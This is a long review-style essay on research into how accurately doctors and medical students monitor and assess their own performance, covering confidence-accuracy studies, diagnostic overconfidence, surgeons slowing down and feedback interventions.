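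In 16 experiments reported by Koriat (2018), people chose between two answers and stated their confidence. More confident answers were more often correct on questions that most people got right, but the relationship reversed on questions that most people got wrong, as in Koriat's earlier work. Confidence was high on questions that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong, and lowest in between. Koriat concluded that many studies find a positive relationship only because they tend to use questions that most people get right, and that people have no general ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

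That conclusion may be too sweeping for medicine. If doctors mostly meet problems for which the obvious answer is correct, confidence will be a reasonable guide most of the time, even if this is a fact about the problems rather than about doctors. It will fail on misleading cases, such as the heart attack that looks like indigestion. (Koriat's dividing line of 50% applies to questions with two options and wouldn't carry over exactly to an exam with five.)

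### Why people do not add up their doubts

Each of the three doctors could have known her exact score by counting the questions she answered. Real people seem to have much of the information they need for a decent estimate, so it is odd that their estimates are so poor.

One possible reason is that they don't keep count. By the end of a test, they may rely on a few memorable questions and their general opinion of themselves.

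Counting also works less well when monitoring is imperfect. If the imaginary student who attempted 70 questions had to answer all 100, she would get about 62 right, because she would miss 20 of the 70 and guess 12 of the other 30 correctly. To correct her count, she would need to know how often her confident answers are wrong and how often her guesses are right. People also differ in how sure they need to be before they answer, so a cautious student and a bold one could know the same amount but attempt very different numbers of questions.

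The Canadian records suggest that this second problem is serious. The strongest candidates flagged 12.4% of questions, the borderline candidates 7.3% and the weakest 4.2%. Within each group, candidates flagged their wrong answers more often than their right ones, but treating a higher total of flags as a sign of a worse score would have ranked the three groups backwards. Better candidates may need to be surer of an answer before leaving it unflagged, or may have more practice using the flagging button.

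Adding up certainty ratings would probably work better. The fifth-years in New Zealand knew more than the second-years and also chose high certainty nearly three times as often. But students know which year they are in, so this difference between year groups doesn't show that adding up the ratings would separate strong students from weak ones in the same class.

### From test questions to patients

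None of these experiments tests whether people notice a problem that nobody has pointed out to them, as a doctor has to when talking to a patient. The doctor may also have to work out what information is missing, whereas an exam question usually supplies everything needed to answer it.

Passing was also easy in Eva and Regehr's experiments, because the researchers had told people to do it and nobody was waiting for an answer. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) found that the effects of letting people withhold answers depend heavily on their incentive to be accurate, as well as on how good their monitoring is. Doctors may have more incentive to answer than to pass, given the drawbacks of asking for help. Two doctors with equally good self-monitoring could therefore behave quite differently in a busy clinic.

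Real decisions also allow responses between answering and passing. In an example from Fraundorf and colleagues, a doctor estimating how long an infection will last might say five weeks, four to six weeks, or two to eight weeks. Laboratory studies suggest that people are fairly good at giving vaguer answers when they are less sure. A doctor might do this without ever thinking she is unable to answer, and a test that only lets her answer or pass would not detect it.

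The examination records also have limits. The licensing exam had serious consequences for candidates but none for patients, and response times partly reflect how candidates managed the clock. The New Zealand students had two weeks to complete each test in their own time, rather than under exam conditions. Response times would be even harder to interpret in a clinic, where a long consultation may mean the doctor is unsure or just that the patient has a lot to say.

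### A comparison at three levels

Fraundorf and colleagues have proposed comparing how accurately the same doctors judge themselves at three levels of detail. Each doctor would rate her competence as a physician, then her knowledge of a topic such as hypertension, then her answer to a particular question about it. Fraundorf and colleagues describe judgements about topics as self-monitoring, but these are global self-assessments with a narrow scope.

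These studies matter partly because a certification programme might use doctors' confidence to choose which topics to test them on. A doctor could rate 30 topics in a few minutes. Ratings of single answers might be more accurate, but the programme could collect them only after asking the questions, when it would already have the doctor's results. They would therefore be of limited use for choosing what to test first.

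The study would need a common scale, such as percentages, to avoid repeating the mismatch between comparisons. Doctors could predict the share of questions they would get right, both overall and on each topic, and then give the chance that each answer was right. Researchers could average a doctor's confidence in her individual answers and see whether it predicted her total score better than her overall estimate did. If it did, she would be losing information when she judged her performance as a whole. If it didn't, her confidence in individual answers would be at least part of the problem, perhaps because some doctors are generally much more confident than others, whatever they know.

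Fraundorf and colleagues also suggest testing whether doctors know when to look something up. Researchers could use the same two rounds as the earlier memory experiments to study when doctors choose to consult an outside source and whether doing so makes their answers more accurate.

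## Studies of doctors and students judging their work on clinical tasks

Patients' problems seldom have an agreed right answer, so researchers studying self-monitoring in clinical work have to find tasks that resemble practice but that they can still score.

Johnson, Durning and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review of self-monitoring in graduate medical education*, collected studies in which doctors training for a specialty judged their own work. They searched five databases for work published between 1999 and October 2022, found 5,363 articles and kept 77. In 65 of the 77, participants judged their work after finishing the task. In the most common kind of study, with 31 examples, trainees judged a procedure they had just performed. Only a small minority of the studies could have detected a doctor noticing a problem in time to act on it.

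Researchers used more than 20 terms for self-monitoring, and only 13 of the studies defined the term they used. Johnson and colleagues think the idea is promising but call the research sparse and heterogeneous. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied without averaging their results, so the evidence on self-monitoring in clinical work comes from individual studies, which disagree.

### Confidence ratings after each ultrasound scan

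In the ultrasound study by Hautz and colleagues, 141 students completed six stations at the end of their course and rated their confidence after each one. Six months later, 127 of them completed another six stations, two of which they had done before. Their median score had fallen slightly, from 36.0 to 34.3 out of 50, and so had their median confidence, from 3.0 to 2.8 out of 5.

Hautz and colleagues averaged each student's six confidence ratings and compared the result with her average score. The correlation was 0.5 at the end of the course and 0.69 six months later. Average confidence therefore accounted for about 25% of the variation in scores at first and 48% later.

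These correlations compare students with each other, which global self-assessment does badly. Zell and Krizan's average correlation for self-ratings in general was 0.29, and the average for medical students was 0.22. The ultrasound students' ratings of individual scans seem to have ranked them much better than overall self-ratings usually do. People taking a trivia test apparently fail to add up their doubts, but here the researchers combined the students' ratings for them. Averaging over six stations also cancels out some of the luck in single scans, such as a patient whose spleen is hard to find.

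The comparison is indirect because Hautz and colleagues did not compare the students' averages with an overall self-rating by the same students. The two correlations are also probably somewhat too high. Each student did six of twelve possible stations, and students who got the harder organs would tend to have both lower scores and lower confidence. The examiner was also in the room, so a student could pick up from his face how the scan was going, which a doctor working alone with a patient can't do. An examiner might also give a confident student a better mark for explaining her images.

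Confidence was still clearly linked to performance in a statistical model that allowed for the station, the examiner and the students' training. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 3.2 more points of performance at the end of the course and 3.8 more at the retest. But the model does not separate differences in confidence between students from differences in one student's confidence from scan to scan, so what Hautz and colleagues call self-monitoring accuracy is only partly resolution.

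The improvement over six months is less certain than the link. The 14 students who missed the retest had tended to score lower than the others on the first test (a median of 32.7) but were just as confident. If the first correlation includes them, their absence from the retest could explain some of the rise. Hautz and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory and did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran.

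There is some further evidence that the students noticed changes in their skills. The study was part of a trial comparing teaching by fellow students with teaching by faculty. Over the six months, students taught by faculty lost both skill and confidence, while those taught by fellow students kept both. Nobody had given the students feedback on their scores, although the style of teaching may have affected their confidence directly.

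Men gave higher confidence ratings than women but performed no better. Overall self-ratings also show this difference, so judging one scan at a time evidently doesn't remove it.

### Certainty that outlasts skill

In *Accuracy of self‐monitoring during learning of radiograph interpretation*, Pusic, Chiaramonte and colleagues (2015) got nearly the opposite result. Medical students learned to read ankle X-rays from 50 online cases, with immediate feedback on each one. They took a 20-case test straight afterwards and another one two weeks later. For every X-ray, they chose between normal and fractured and said whether they were definitely or probably right.

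Students' accuracy fell from 59% to 53% over the two weeks, but they were no less certain, choosing "definitely" for 17.6% of cases on the first test and 19.5% on the second. Their definite answers were right more often than their probable ones, but the gap narrowed. The published odds ratios imply that roughly 68% of definite answers and 57% of probable ones were right on the first test, compared with 56% and 52% on the second.

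Someone guessing between two options will get about half the cases right. By the second test the students were close to that, so they had little knowledge left for their certainty to reflect. Their mistake was failing to notice how much they had forgotten, which fits the laboratory finding that people rarely account for forgetting unless the question mentions it. Only 115 of the 988 students Pusic and colleagues approached completed both tests, and keener students may judge themselves differently.

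Hautz and colleagues suggest that the studies differed partly because their own scales for skill and confidence were finer, so they may have been able to detect smaller changes. They also suggest that an ultrasound scan provides many more cues. A student doing a scan knows how long she took to find the kidney, whether the image is any good, and how easily she answered the examiner's questions. A student looking at an ankle X-ray has little to go on except how quickly an answer comes and how closely the picture resembles ones she remembers. The explanation based on cues comes from the theory itself and seems a good one, but confirming it would take a study that varied only the number of cues.

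The retests also came at different times. Skill may fade faster than confidence, leaving people overconfident in the weeks after a course and more realistic by six months. If so, doctors would be at most risk soon after training, when they would be least likely to ask for a refresher. Researchers could check this by testing the same people several times over the six months.

### Experience, ability and the difficulty of the case

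In *Self-monitoring accuracy does not increase throughout undergraduate medical education* (2020), Kämmer, Hautz and März analysed more than 390,000 answers to the Berlin progress test, a 200-question exam, from 3,145 medical students in ten different semesters. Students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and 86% of the answers they gave with high confidence were right. They also spent longer on questions they had first answered wrongly. Apart from the first semester, students in later semesters were no more accurate at self-monitoring than those in earlier ones.

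The New Zealand results fit this. In Tweed and colleagues' figures, second-year students' answers were 52 percentage points more accurate when given with high certainty than when given with none. Among fifth-years, who knew far more, the gap was 48 points. Hautz and colleagues cite two other studies that followed students through medical school and found little change.

In 2019, Hautz, Kämmer and others reported a somewhat different result for clinical cases. They gave 283 students from five years of medical school six patients to diagnose on a computer. The students' confidence averaged 57.3% when they were right and 41.8% when they were wrong, and they took about twice as long over the cases they got wrong (52.0 seconds against 25.6). The difference in confidence varied with the difficulty of the case and the student's seniority, but not with overall ability or gender.

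The researchers suggest that seniority matters when ability does not because students notice when they are struggling with a particular case, but have no general talent for knowing when they are right. A beginner who struggles with all six patients has no easier case for comparison, while a senior student who finds four of them straightforward will notice the other two. On this account, the senior student appears to monitor herself better mainly because she succeeds more often. However, six cases are few for measuring any one student's self-monitoring, so the study could have missed a modest effect of ability. Stronger candidates in the Canadian licensing exam did show larger differences between their right and wrong answers.

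Still, a hospital probably could not identify doctors who are good at knowing when they are wrong and rely on them, because a doctor who reliably spots her errors in cardiology may miss them in a specialty where the problems look deceptively familiar.

Studies that compare doctors at different career stages do not give a consistent answer either. *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2018) found that specialists rated their performance on three new cases more accurately than students did. *Assessing the accuracy and certainty in interpreting chest X-rays* (Satia, Bashagha and colleagues, 2013) found that consultants and specialist registrars scored highest on ten X-rays and were also the most certain, while junior trainees were the least certain. But the same pattern would appear if juniors simply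 assumed that juniors do worse.

In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a European study of facial melanoma, participants diagnosed skin lesions from images. Their highly confident diagnoses were right 76% to 80% of the time, with similar accuracy in all four experience groups.

### Confidence in difficult diagnoses

The evidence so far comes mostly from students. Two American studies of practising doctors are much less encouraging, and researchers often cite them as proof that doctors do not know when they are wrong.

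In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (2005), Friedman, Gatti and colleagues wrote two- to four-page summaries of 36 difficult cases. They gave nine cases each to 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists. Participants listed possible diagnoses and rated how likely they would be to seek help at that point. The researchers treated this rating as a measure of confidence and counted a list as correct if it included the true diagnosis.

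According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), participants were correct in 40% of cases, and their confidence matched their correctness in 68%. Because some of that agreement would occur by chance, Friedman and colleagues used kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judgements agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.31 overall, 0.29 for faculty, 0.23 for residents and 0.35 for students.

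These figures allow a rough reconstruction of what participants would have done about their right and wrong diagnoses.

| Group | Correct | Would seek help when wrong | Would seek help when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 50% | 74% | 46% |
| Residents | 44% | 73% | 50% |
| Students | 26% | 93% | 63% |

The faculty would have asked for help with about three-quarters of the cases they got wrong and nearly half of those they got right. Students would have asked for help with almost all their errors, partly because they would have asked about most cases. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that the students knew the cases were too hard for them.

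This result is closer to those of the exam studies than it looks. At the rates Agrawal, Norman and Eva found, the imaginary student who skipped 30 questions out of 100 would have chosen correctly between answering and skipping 68% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.29, which almost exactly matches Friedman's figures. One group of researchers described this amount of insight as evidence that people monitor themselves, and the other as a warning that doctors may be unaware of their errors, and both descriptions are fair.

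Some of the apparent underconfidence may also have been reasonable. The summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis, and a doctor who listed the right disease fifth had good reason to want advice.

Friedman was mainly interested in software that helps doctors make diagnoses. If such a program gave advice only when asked, the faculty in this study would have received no help on about a quarter of their errors. But doctors may ignore a program that always gives advice, or follow its advice and abandon a correct diagnosis.

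### Meyer's easy and hard cases

Ashley Meyer and colleagues reported a more serious failure in 2013. They gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received information in four steps, from the patient's history to the definitive test results, and stated their diagnoses and their confidence after each. HealthDay's *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) reports that the doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

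Accuracy thus fell by about 50 percentage points while confidence fell by less than one point on a ten-point scale. If a rating of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, the doctors were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. (Some of them may not have thought of the scale in that way.)

Before seeing the definitive results, the doctors could ask for more tests, a second opinion, informal advice from a colleague, a referral or reference materials. They asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, but Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval* reports that they did not ask for more second opinions or referrals. More confident doctors requested fewer tests. Since difficulty hardly affected their confidence, harder cases did little to prompt further testing.

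In CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast about malpractice risk, Meyer's co-author Hardeep Singh said that doctors did not seek help when they most needed it. That is slightly too strong, because they did look more things up. But they were apparently no more willing than usual to consult another person, perhaps because they worried that person would think less of them.

The study is good evidence that doctors can be confidently wrong, but it used only two hard cases, one of them a 68-year-old man with fever, tiredness and painful shoulders. When 94% of doctors miss a diagnosis, some other diagnosis probably looks convincing, and Koriat's experiments suggest that confidence is misleading on such questions. If all 118 doctors attempted both hard cases, only about 14 of their 236 diagnoses were correct, which is too few to show whether doctors who got a hard case right felt surer than those who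 got it wrong. Two cases also cannot show how often doctors meet patients like these.

Other studies suggest that confidence sometimes falls when cases get harder. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025), physiotherapists rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on an easy case and about 62 on both a medium and a difficult one. Their ratings reflected that both cases were harder than the easy one, but not that the difficult case was harder than the medium one.

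### Noticing difficulty without asking for help

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) reports an experiment with internal medicine residents. After diagnosing a case wrongly, residents said it had been more complex and had taken more effort than the cases they got right. The differences were fairly large, at 0.67 and 0.81 standard deviations. So the residents had information about which of their diagnoses were doubtful.

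The doctors made little use of their doubts when deciding whether to look something up. They wanted to consult additional resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference too small to be statistically significant in this study. The result does not rule out a modest real difference, but the doctors wanted more resources in most cases whether they were right or wrong.

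The residents' average confidence was also a poor guide to who diagnosed more accurately. It accounted for only 3% of the variation in average accuracy, a correlation of about 0.17. This seriously qualifies the ultrasound result, because it shows that averaging people's momentary judgements does not always rank them by ability. The residents were all at a similar stage of training, which would lower the correlation, and a written case provides fewer cues than a scan. Some doctors may also be more confident than others regardless of what they know, a difference that averaging would not remove.

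In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* (2022), rheumatologists were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They put their chance of being right at 61% on average when their first three suggestions included the true diagnosis, and at 55% when they did not. Only 42% of their lists of three included it.

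The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was 6 points for the rheumatologists, compared with about 15 for the students diagnosing six patients in 2019 and 24 for Agrawal's students answering exam questions. The studies differ in too many ways for this to be a reliable trend, but it suggests caution about using results from exam studies to estimate how well doctors will judge their own work with patients.

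### How common overconfidence is

In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies of confidence in diagnosis published up to February 2024. Thirty-three compared confidence with accuracy, and the reviewers concluded that the two rarely matched.

Fraundorf and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in their review. They found that monitoring can be reasonably accurate, because people are on average somewhat more likely to be right when they are more confident. The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Fraundorf and colleagues drew largely on general research into memory and knowledge, and called monitoring reasonable while admitting that it was imperfect. Aiyer and colleagues looked only at medical diagnosis and asked for a close match between confidence and accuracy. The 33 studies they reviewed measured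 that match in several ways, including calibration, resolution and correlations across people, so readers can't tell from their conclusion which of these doctors are worst at.

Some of the studies found that clinicians, particularly trainees, underrated their accuracy. Underconfidence can also harm patients, because it can delay treatment or lead to unnecessary tests.

Part of the problem is that some things raise confidence more than accuracy. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians judged a single patient several times, with more information at each stage. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy improved only a little. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which additional information made clinicians more confident even though it had no diagnostic value, and others in which an early suggestion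 from somebody else was hard to ignore. A doctor who reads a long set of notes before seeing the patient may therefore feel surer without being more likely to be right.

Studies of how doctors' confidence relates to their decisions have had mixed results. In one study, less confident hospital doctors ordered more tests. In another, pathologists whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely were more likely to request further tests when unsure. But one study linked higher confidence to more referrals, the opposite of what one would expect if doctors referred patients because they lacked the expertise to treat them. Perhaps confident doctors are surer which specialist a patient needs.

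More than half of the 77 studies used written cases. These have a known right answer, but a patient in a written case can't get worse, come back next week or look unexpectedly pale. In one comparison, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Thirteen studies questioned clinicians about real patients, but such studies often had no established diagnosis to compare with the clinicians' confidence. There is therefore least evidence about accuracy with real patients, where it matters most.

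### Surgeons who slow down

In all these experiments, researchers ask doctors how sure they are, but during an operation surgeons have to notice for themselves that something needs more attention. *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton and Regehr, 2010) examines how they do this. Moulton, Regehr and their colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons at four academic medical centres for an hour each. They also watched five surgeons perform 29 operations on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, over 147 hours.

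Researchers found four forms of the shift from routine to effortful work, which Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) describes in detail. A surgeon may stop operating to look at the scans again or ask a colleague. She may remove distractions, for instance by telling people to be quiet. She may drop out of a conversation while others continue it, or briefly attend to a minor problem as she operates. Her hands do not necessarily slow down. Some surgeons objected to the idea that they ever worked on autopilot and said they always kept watch in the background.

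In a companion article with the same main title as the 2007 paper, *Slowing down when you should*, the researchers distinguished planned from unplanned slowing down. A surgeon removing a thyroid gland may plan to slow down because she knows that tying the vessels at its upper end will take concentration, or because she has seen something odd on the patient's scan. She slows down without planning to when she meets something unexpected, such as a tumour stuck to the surrounding tissue. Fatigue and confidence affected whether surgeons slowed down.

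Eva and Regehr's account of self-monitoring is mostly about unplanned pauses, but planned ones may be safer. A surgeon who always stops before the dangerous step does so because of what surgeons already know about the operation, so the pause protects her even when she feels no doubt.

That protection matters because the researchers also found that surgeons sometimes stayed in automatic mode when they should have left it, which led to errors or near misses. They called this drifting. HealthLeaders quotes one surgeon from the article as saying that injuries to the bile duct "always happen in easy gall bladders". In his own case, the team had been chatting and had not been as careful as they should have been. The theory of cues predicts this failure, since an operation that feels easy gives the surgeon no reason to slow down.

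Interviews and observation are well suited to this kind of work because they show that slowing down happens outside the laboratory, what it looks like, and what surgeons think triggers it. A numerical study could easily have missed signs such as a surgeon no longer joining in the conversation.

These studies can't show that slowing down prevents injuries. The researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement and had no comparison group, so surgeons with worse results may slow down just as often. Hindsight can also distort surgeons' memories. After an injury, surgeons naturally remember having been inattentive, but nobody goes back over the many routine operations in which the team chatted and nothing went wrong. Moulton and her co-authors acknowledged that an error is often the only evidence of drifting. Researchers therefore can't count how often drifting happens or work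 out how much it adds to the risk.

To measure how accurately surgeons judge when to slow down, researchers would need to know when they should. St-Martin, in Moulton's research group, tried to find out by showing edited videos of gall bladder operations to ten surgeons, each of whom had performed more than 250 such operations. The surgeons thought aloud as they watched. St-Martin hoped they would become concerned at the same points, which could then serve as a standard for teaching and assessing others. They agreed about some moments but varied considerably overall. Some may have missed real dangers, or they may have had different but equally safe ways of operating. Until researchers can tell which, they can't assume that a surgeon who carries on where a colleague would have paused has made a mistake.

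## Trials of feedback and the move to outside checks

In response to this evidence, some medical educators have tried to make doctors better judges of their own work, usually by giving them feedback. Others have tried to make practice depend less on doctors' self-assessments by collecting data on their work and other people's views of it. The first approach is easier to test in a trial, but its gains so far are small and narrow.

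### Watching a video and rating again

A recording might show a surgeon something she missed while operating. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians* (Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies in which people rated their performance before and after watching a video. They watched themselves, a "benchmark" performance, usually by an expert, or both. In five of the studies, self-ratings moved significantly closer to an outside measure of performance.

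The review provides little evidence about experienced doctors, because only six of the 240 participants were fully qualified specialists and 217 were in specialist training. It also provides little evidence about work with real patients, because eight of the nine studies used simulators, simulated patients, mock oral exams or, in one case, anaesthetised pigs. In the ninth, nine surgical residents watched recordings of keyhole operations they had performed a week or so earlier, and their self-ratings became no more accurate.

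Six of the nine studies had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same performance twice. In the largest randomised trial, by Scaffidi and colleagues (2019), 51 novices performed a simulated gastroscopy and then watched a video of themselves, an expert or both. Watching only themselves made no difference. Pattni and colleagues think the expert video worked best, because that group did better than the group that watched both. Scaffidi and colleagues favour the combination, because the group that watched both improved over time. With 17 people in each group, the trial is too small to show which is better.

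Novices may gain little from watching themselves because they may not know what a good gastroscopy looks like. More experienced trainees may learn more from watching themselves than from watching an expert. In a 2003 study by Ward, MacRae and colleagues, 26 senior surgical trainees judged their operating more accurately after watching themselves on video, and then watching an expert's video brought no further improvement. Pattni and colleagues suggest that these trainees already knew the standard and lacked only an objective record of their own work. However, all the trainees watched the expert's video second, when they had less room to improve.

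Practice alone may even make self-assessment less accurate. In *Are General Surgery Residents Accurate Assessors of Their Own Flexible Endoscopy Skills?*, Vyasa, Willis and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 30 first-year residents to practise a lower-bowel examination on a simulator with no video, after watching a video of themselves, or after watching a video of an expert. The residents who watched the expert became better at judging their time and efficiency, while those who only practised became worse at judging their own performance. Each group had only ten people, but the result is a reason not to assume that experience alone will correct self-judgement.

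All these gains were in rating a single performance after it was over. They don't show that anyone became better at judging their overall skill as a surgeon, or at noticing trouble early enough to stop. Most of the studies retested accuracy right after the video, and the review contains no evidence that any improvement lasted for months.

### Rubrics and guided self-rating

Written criteria have improved the accuracy of self-assessment more often than video has. *Educational interventions that improve the accuracy of self-assessment in health professions* (Wiseman, Spencer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies with 3,127 participants. Sixteen of the studies were from medicine and the rest from dentistry, pharmacy, nursing and similar fields. Self-assessment rubrics, which describe performance at each level, improved accuracy in 11 of 14 studies, compared with 5 of 12 for video. Verbal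 feedback, electronic portfolios and simulation were each tested in two studies and improved accuracy in both. Coaching improved accuracy in one study, while a set of lectures and an internet-based application each failed to do so in one.

Like the count in the JAMA review, this count doesn't show how large the effects were, and one or two favourable studies of coaching or portfolios are very weak evidence. The result for rubrics is more convincing because it comes from more studies and fits the fairly good agreement between the Beijing anaesthesia residents and their supervisors, who both used the same descriptions of each level.

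But a rubric may help mainly by making the question clearer. If a student and an examiner both know that a 4 means finding the kidney without help, they will agree more often even if the student is no more perceptive than before. That is still useful, but the benefit might disappear when she works without the rubric.

Some training programmes build such ratings into daily work. Lee and Ross (2022), in *A Comparison of Resident-Completed and Preceptor-Completed Formative Workplace-Based Assessments*, studied a Canadian family medicine programme that teaches residents to use outside evidence when they assess themselves. After seeing a patient, a resident discusses the consultation with the supervising doctor, and either may then write a short note rating the resident's performance on a three-point scale. First-year residents gave themselves the top rating in 44.5% of their notes, and supervisors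 gave it in 43.5% of theirs. In the second year, the figures were 60.6% and 49%.

Lee and Ross think the difference in the second year has little practical significance. That seems generous, since residents' top ratings rose by 16 percentage points between the two years while supervisors' ratings of them rose by less than six. The close match in the first year is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the figures are group totals and the residents and supervisors were not necessarily rating the same consultations. Residents also wrote their notes after the discussion, so they had usually heard the supervisor's opinion.

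### Telling doctors whether they were right

Video and rubrics suit tasks that someone can watch. For a diagnosis, the obvious feedback is to tell the doctor the correct answer. Three Dutch trials have tested whether this makes doctors' confidence ratings more accurate, and their results seem to conflict.

In the first trial, Nederhand and colleagues gave 42 specialists and 43 second-year medical students three written cases and told a randomly chosen half of the participants the correct diagnoses. Everyone then diagnosed three new cases without being told the answers. The researchers converted both confidence and correctness to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between them on each new case. The gap averaged 0.18 for participants who had seen the earlier answers and 0.26 for the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

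The cases were easy, with specialists scoring 91% across all six and students 66%. A specialist who claimed high confidence every time, without considering the individual patient, would have had an average gap of about 0.09, smaller than the 0.14 averaged by specialists who had seen the earlier answers. Uniformly high confidence can therefore produce a better score on this measure, and people who have just learned that they were right may simply become surer of everything.

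*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) tested feedback on harder cases and found no benefit. The study gave 69 trainee general practitioners 12 cases, and they diagnosed fewer than half correctly. As feedback, half of the trainees saw the correct diagnosis after each case. The average gap between confidence and correctness was 0.46 with feedback and 0.42 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

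The feedback made trainees less confident in their correct diagnoses. Without feedback, their confidence averaged 6.5 out of 9 when they were right and 5.3 when they were wrong. With feedback, the averages were 5.9 and 5.1. The gap between right and wrong diagnoses narrowed, so if anything resolution got worse. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that trainees who had just seen their mistakes became more cautious about every case. The two trials are consistent if feedback mainly raises people's general confidence after easy cases and lowers it after hard ones.

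A doctor might need to know why she was wrong before she can recognise a similar mistake. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, tested this with 20 chest X-rays. One group of interns got no feedback, another learned only whether each answer was right, and a third got the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to identify it. The 116 interns who finished the trial then diagnosed ten new X-rays on their own.

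Both kinds of feedback made the interns better at reading X-rays. They got 49% of the new X-rays right after no feedback, 65% after simple feedback and 68% after explanations. Their average confidence was 5.7 out of 10 without feedback and 6.4 with either kind. If a rating of 5.7 means 57%, as the researchers assumed, the interns without feedback were overconfident by about eight percentage points and the other two groups were slightly underconfident. Confidence matched accuracy more closely after feedback mostly because the interns gave better answers. Their accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points and their confidence by only six or seven.

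Staal and colleagues measured the accuracy of self-judgement differently, by how closely interns' average confidence tracked their average scores. Their figures correspond to correlations of about 0.22 without feedback, 0.35 with simple feedback and 0.44 with explanations. With roughly 40 interns in each group, differences of this size could well be due to chance. On difficult X-rays, confidence and scores were almost unrelated in every group, although the test contained only two such X-rays. The researchers say it is unclear whether the interns had become better at judging their answers or just better at answering.

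None of the three trials retested people weeks later. That evidence would be worth having before relying on a short course of feedback, because the students who forgot how to read ankle X-rays were still certain about them.

The trials also didn't test global self-assessment, though feedback can change people's overall opinion of their performance. In a psychology experiment reported in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, researchers gave people mostly positive or mostly negative feedback on two simple tasks. People's overall estimates of how well they had done rose or fell sharply with the feedback, although their performance stayed the same. Feedback therefore improves an overall judgement only if it reflects a fair sample of the person's work.

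Doctors rarely learn the outcomes of a representative sample of their cases. For example, an emergency doctor might recognise 60 out of 100 strokes and later hear about only one of the 40 she missed. She would remember 60 successes and one failure, so she may think she catches 98% of strokes. Clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they often learned the outcome only if a patient came back. Otherwise they looked up the records of patients they were curious or worried about. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means they mostly check cases they already doubted, and a doctor who never follows up her confident diagnoses will not discover which of them were wrong.

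### The people and data doctors rely on

Eva, Armson and colleagues (2012) argued that improving performance and improving self-assessment may need to be separate goals. A doctor can benefit from an audit without getting better at predicting its result. Self-assessment can also be useful even when it is inaccurate. In *Informing factors and outcomes of self-assessment practices in medical education*, Zheng, He and Lei (2024) reviewed 39 studies that treated self-assessment as a way of learning, excluding those that looked only at accuracy. Most found benefits for students' attitudes or skills, especially when the students also had clear guidelines and feedback.

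This is the thinking behind informed self-assessment, which means judging one's own performance using outside data and other people's feedback. To find out how it works in practice, Sargeant and colleagues held 17 focus groups in 2008 with 134 students, residents and practising doctors from eight programmes in Europe and North America. All the programmes included some formal self-assessment and all the participants were volunteers, so they were probably more open to feedback than most.

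Students and residents could ask supervisors how they were doing, but they often got no answer or one they found unhelpful. The 49 practising doctors had few sources of direct feedback. They compared notes with colleagues and sometimes discovered that a colleague did something they had never thought of doing. Some relied on very broad signs of success. One reasoned that he must be doing something right because many of his patients had stayed with him for 25 years. But patients may stay with a doctor because he is kind or because there is no other practice nearby.

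The doctors also used their own feelings as evidence. A family doctor described a night when the delivery room called him and he did not know what to do. It frightened him, and he decided to stop delivering babies. His self-monitoring changed his global self-assessment, which Eva and Regehr doubt will happen reliably. It happened here because the experience was too alarming to explain away. Smaller doubts are easier to forget, and one doctor said that anyone who gets through a whole day without questioning himself should ask why.

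Doctors who work alone lack most of these sources, and participants regarded isolation as a warning sign. Members of small learning groups, by contrast, said they trusted each other enough to admit when they didn't know something, which gave everyone a chance to correct it.

### Why unwelcome feedback fails to persuade

Doctors don't always believe outside data about their work. Some of the people Sargeant and colleagues interviewed ignored or rejected feedback that contradicted their view of themselves, even when it was better than they expected. One doctor who failed an insurance company's audit attributed the result to having unusual patients, working alone and keeping paper records. Any of these might have affected the result, but almost every practice is unusual in some way, so a doctor who wants an excuse can usually find one.

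Sometimes people had good reason to discount feedback. Trainees gave little weight to supervisors who had hardly ever watched them work, and one described supervisors who asked what to put on the form and then ticked the boxes. Different supervisors also told the same trainee to do a procedure in different ways. Given how poorly supervisors' ratings agree, it would be unfair to call every rejection defensive. Others first took a bad rating as proof that they weren't fit to be doctors, then calmed down and accepted that they needed to work on one skill.

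*Tensions in informed self-assessment* (2011), a further analysis of the same focus groups, describes people who wanted feedback but feared it. Colleagues found it awkward to give because they had to keep working together and didn't want to damage a friendship. Trainees also said they needed some confidence before they could ask for detailed criticism. The people who most need to hear that something is wrong may therefore be among the least likely to ask.

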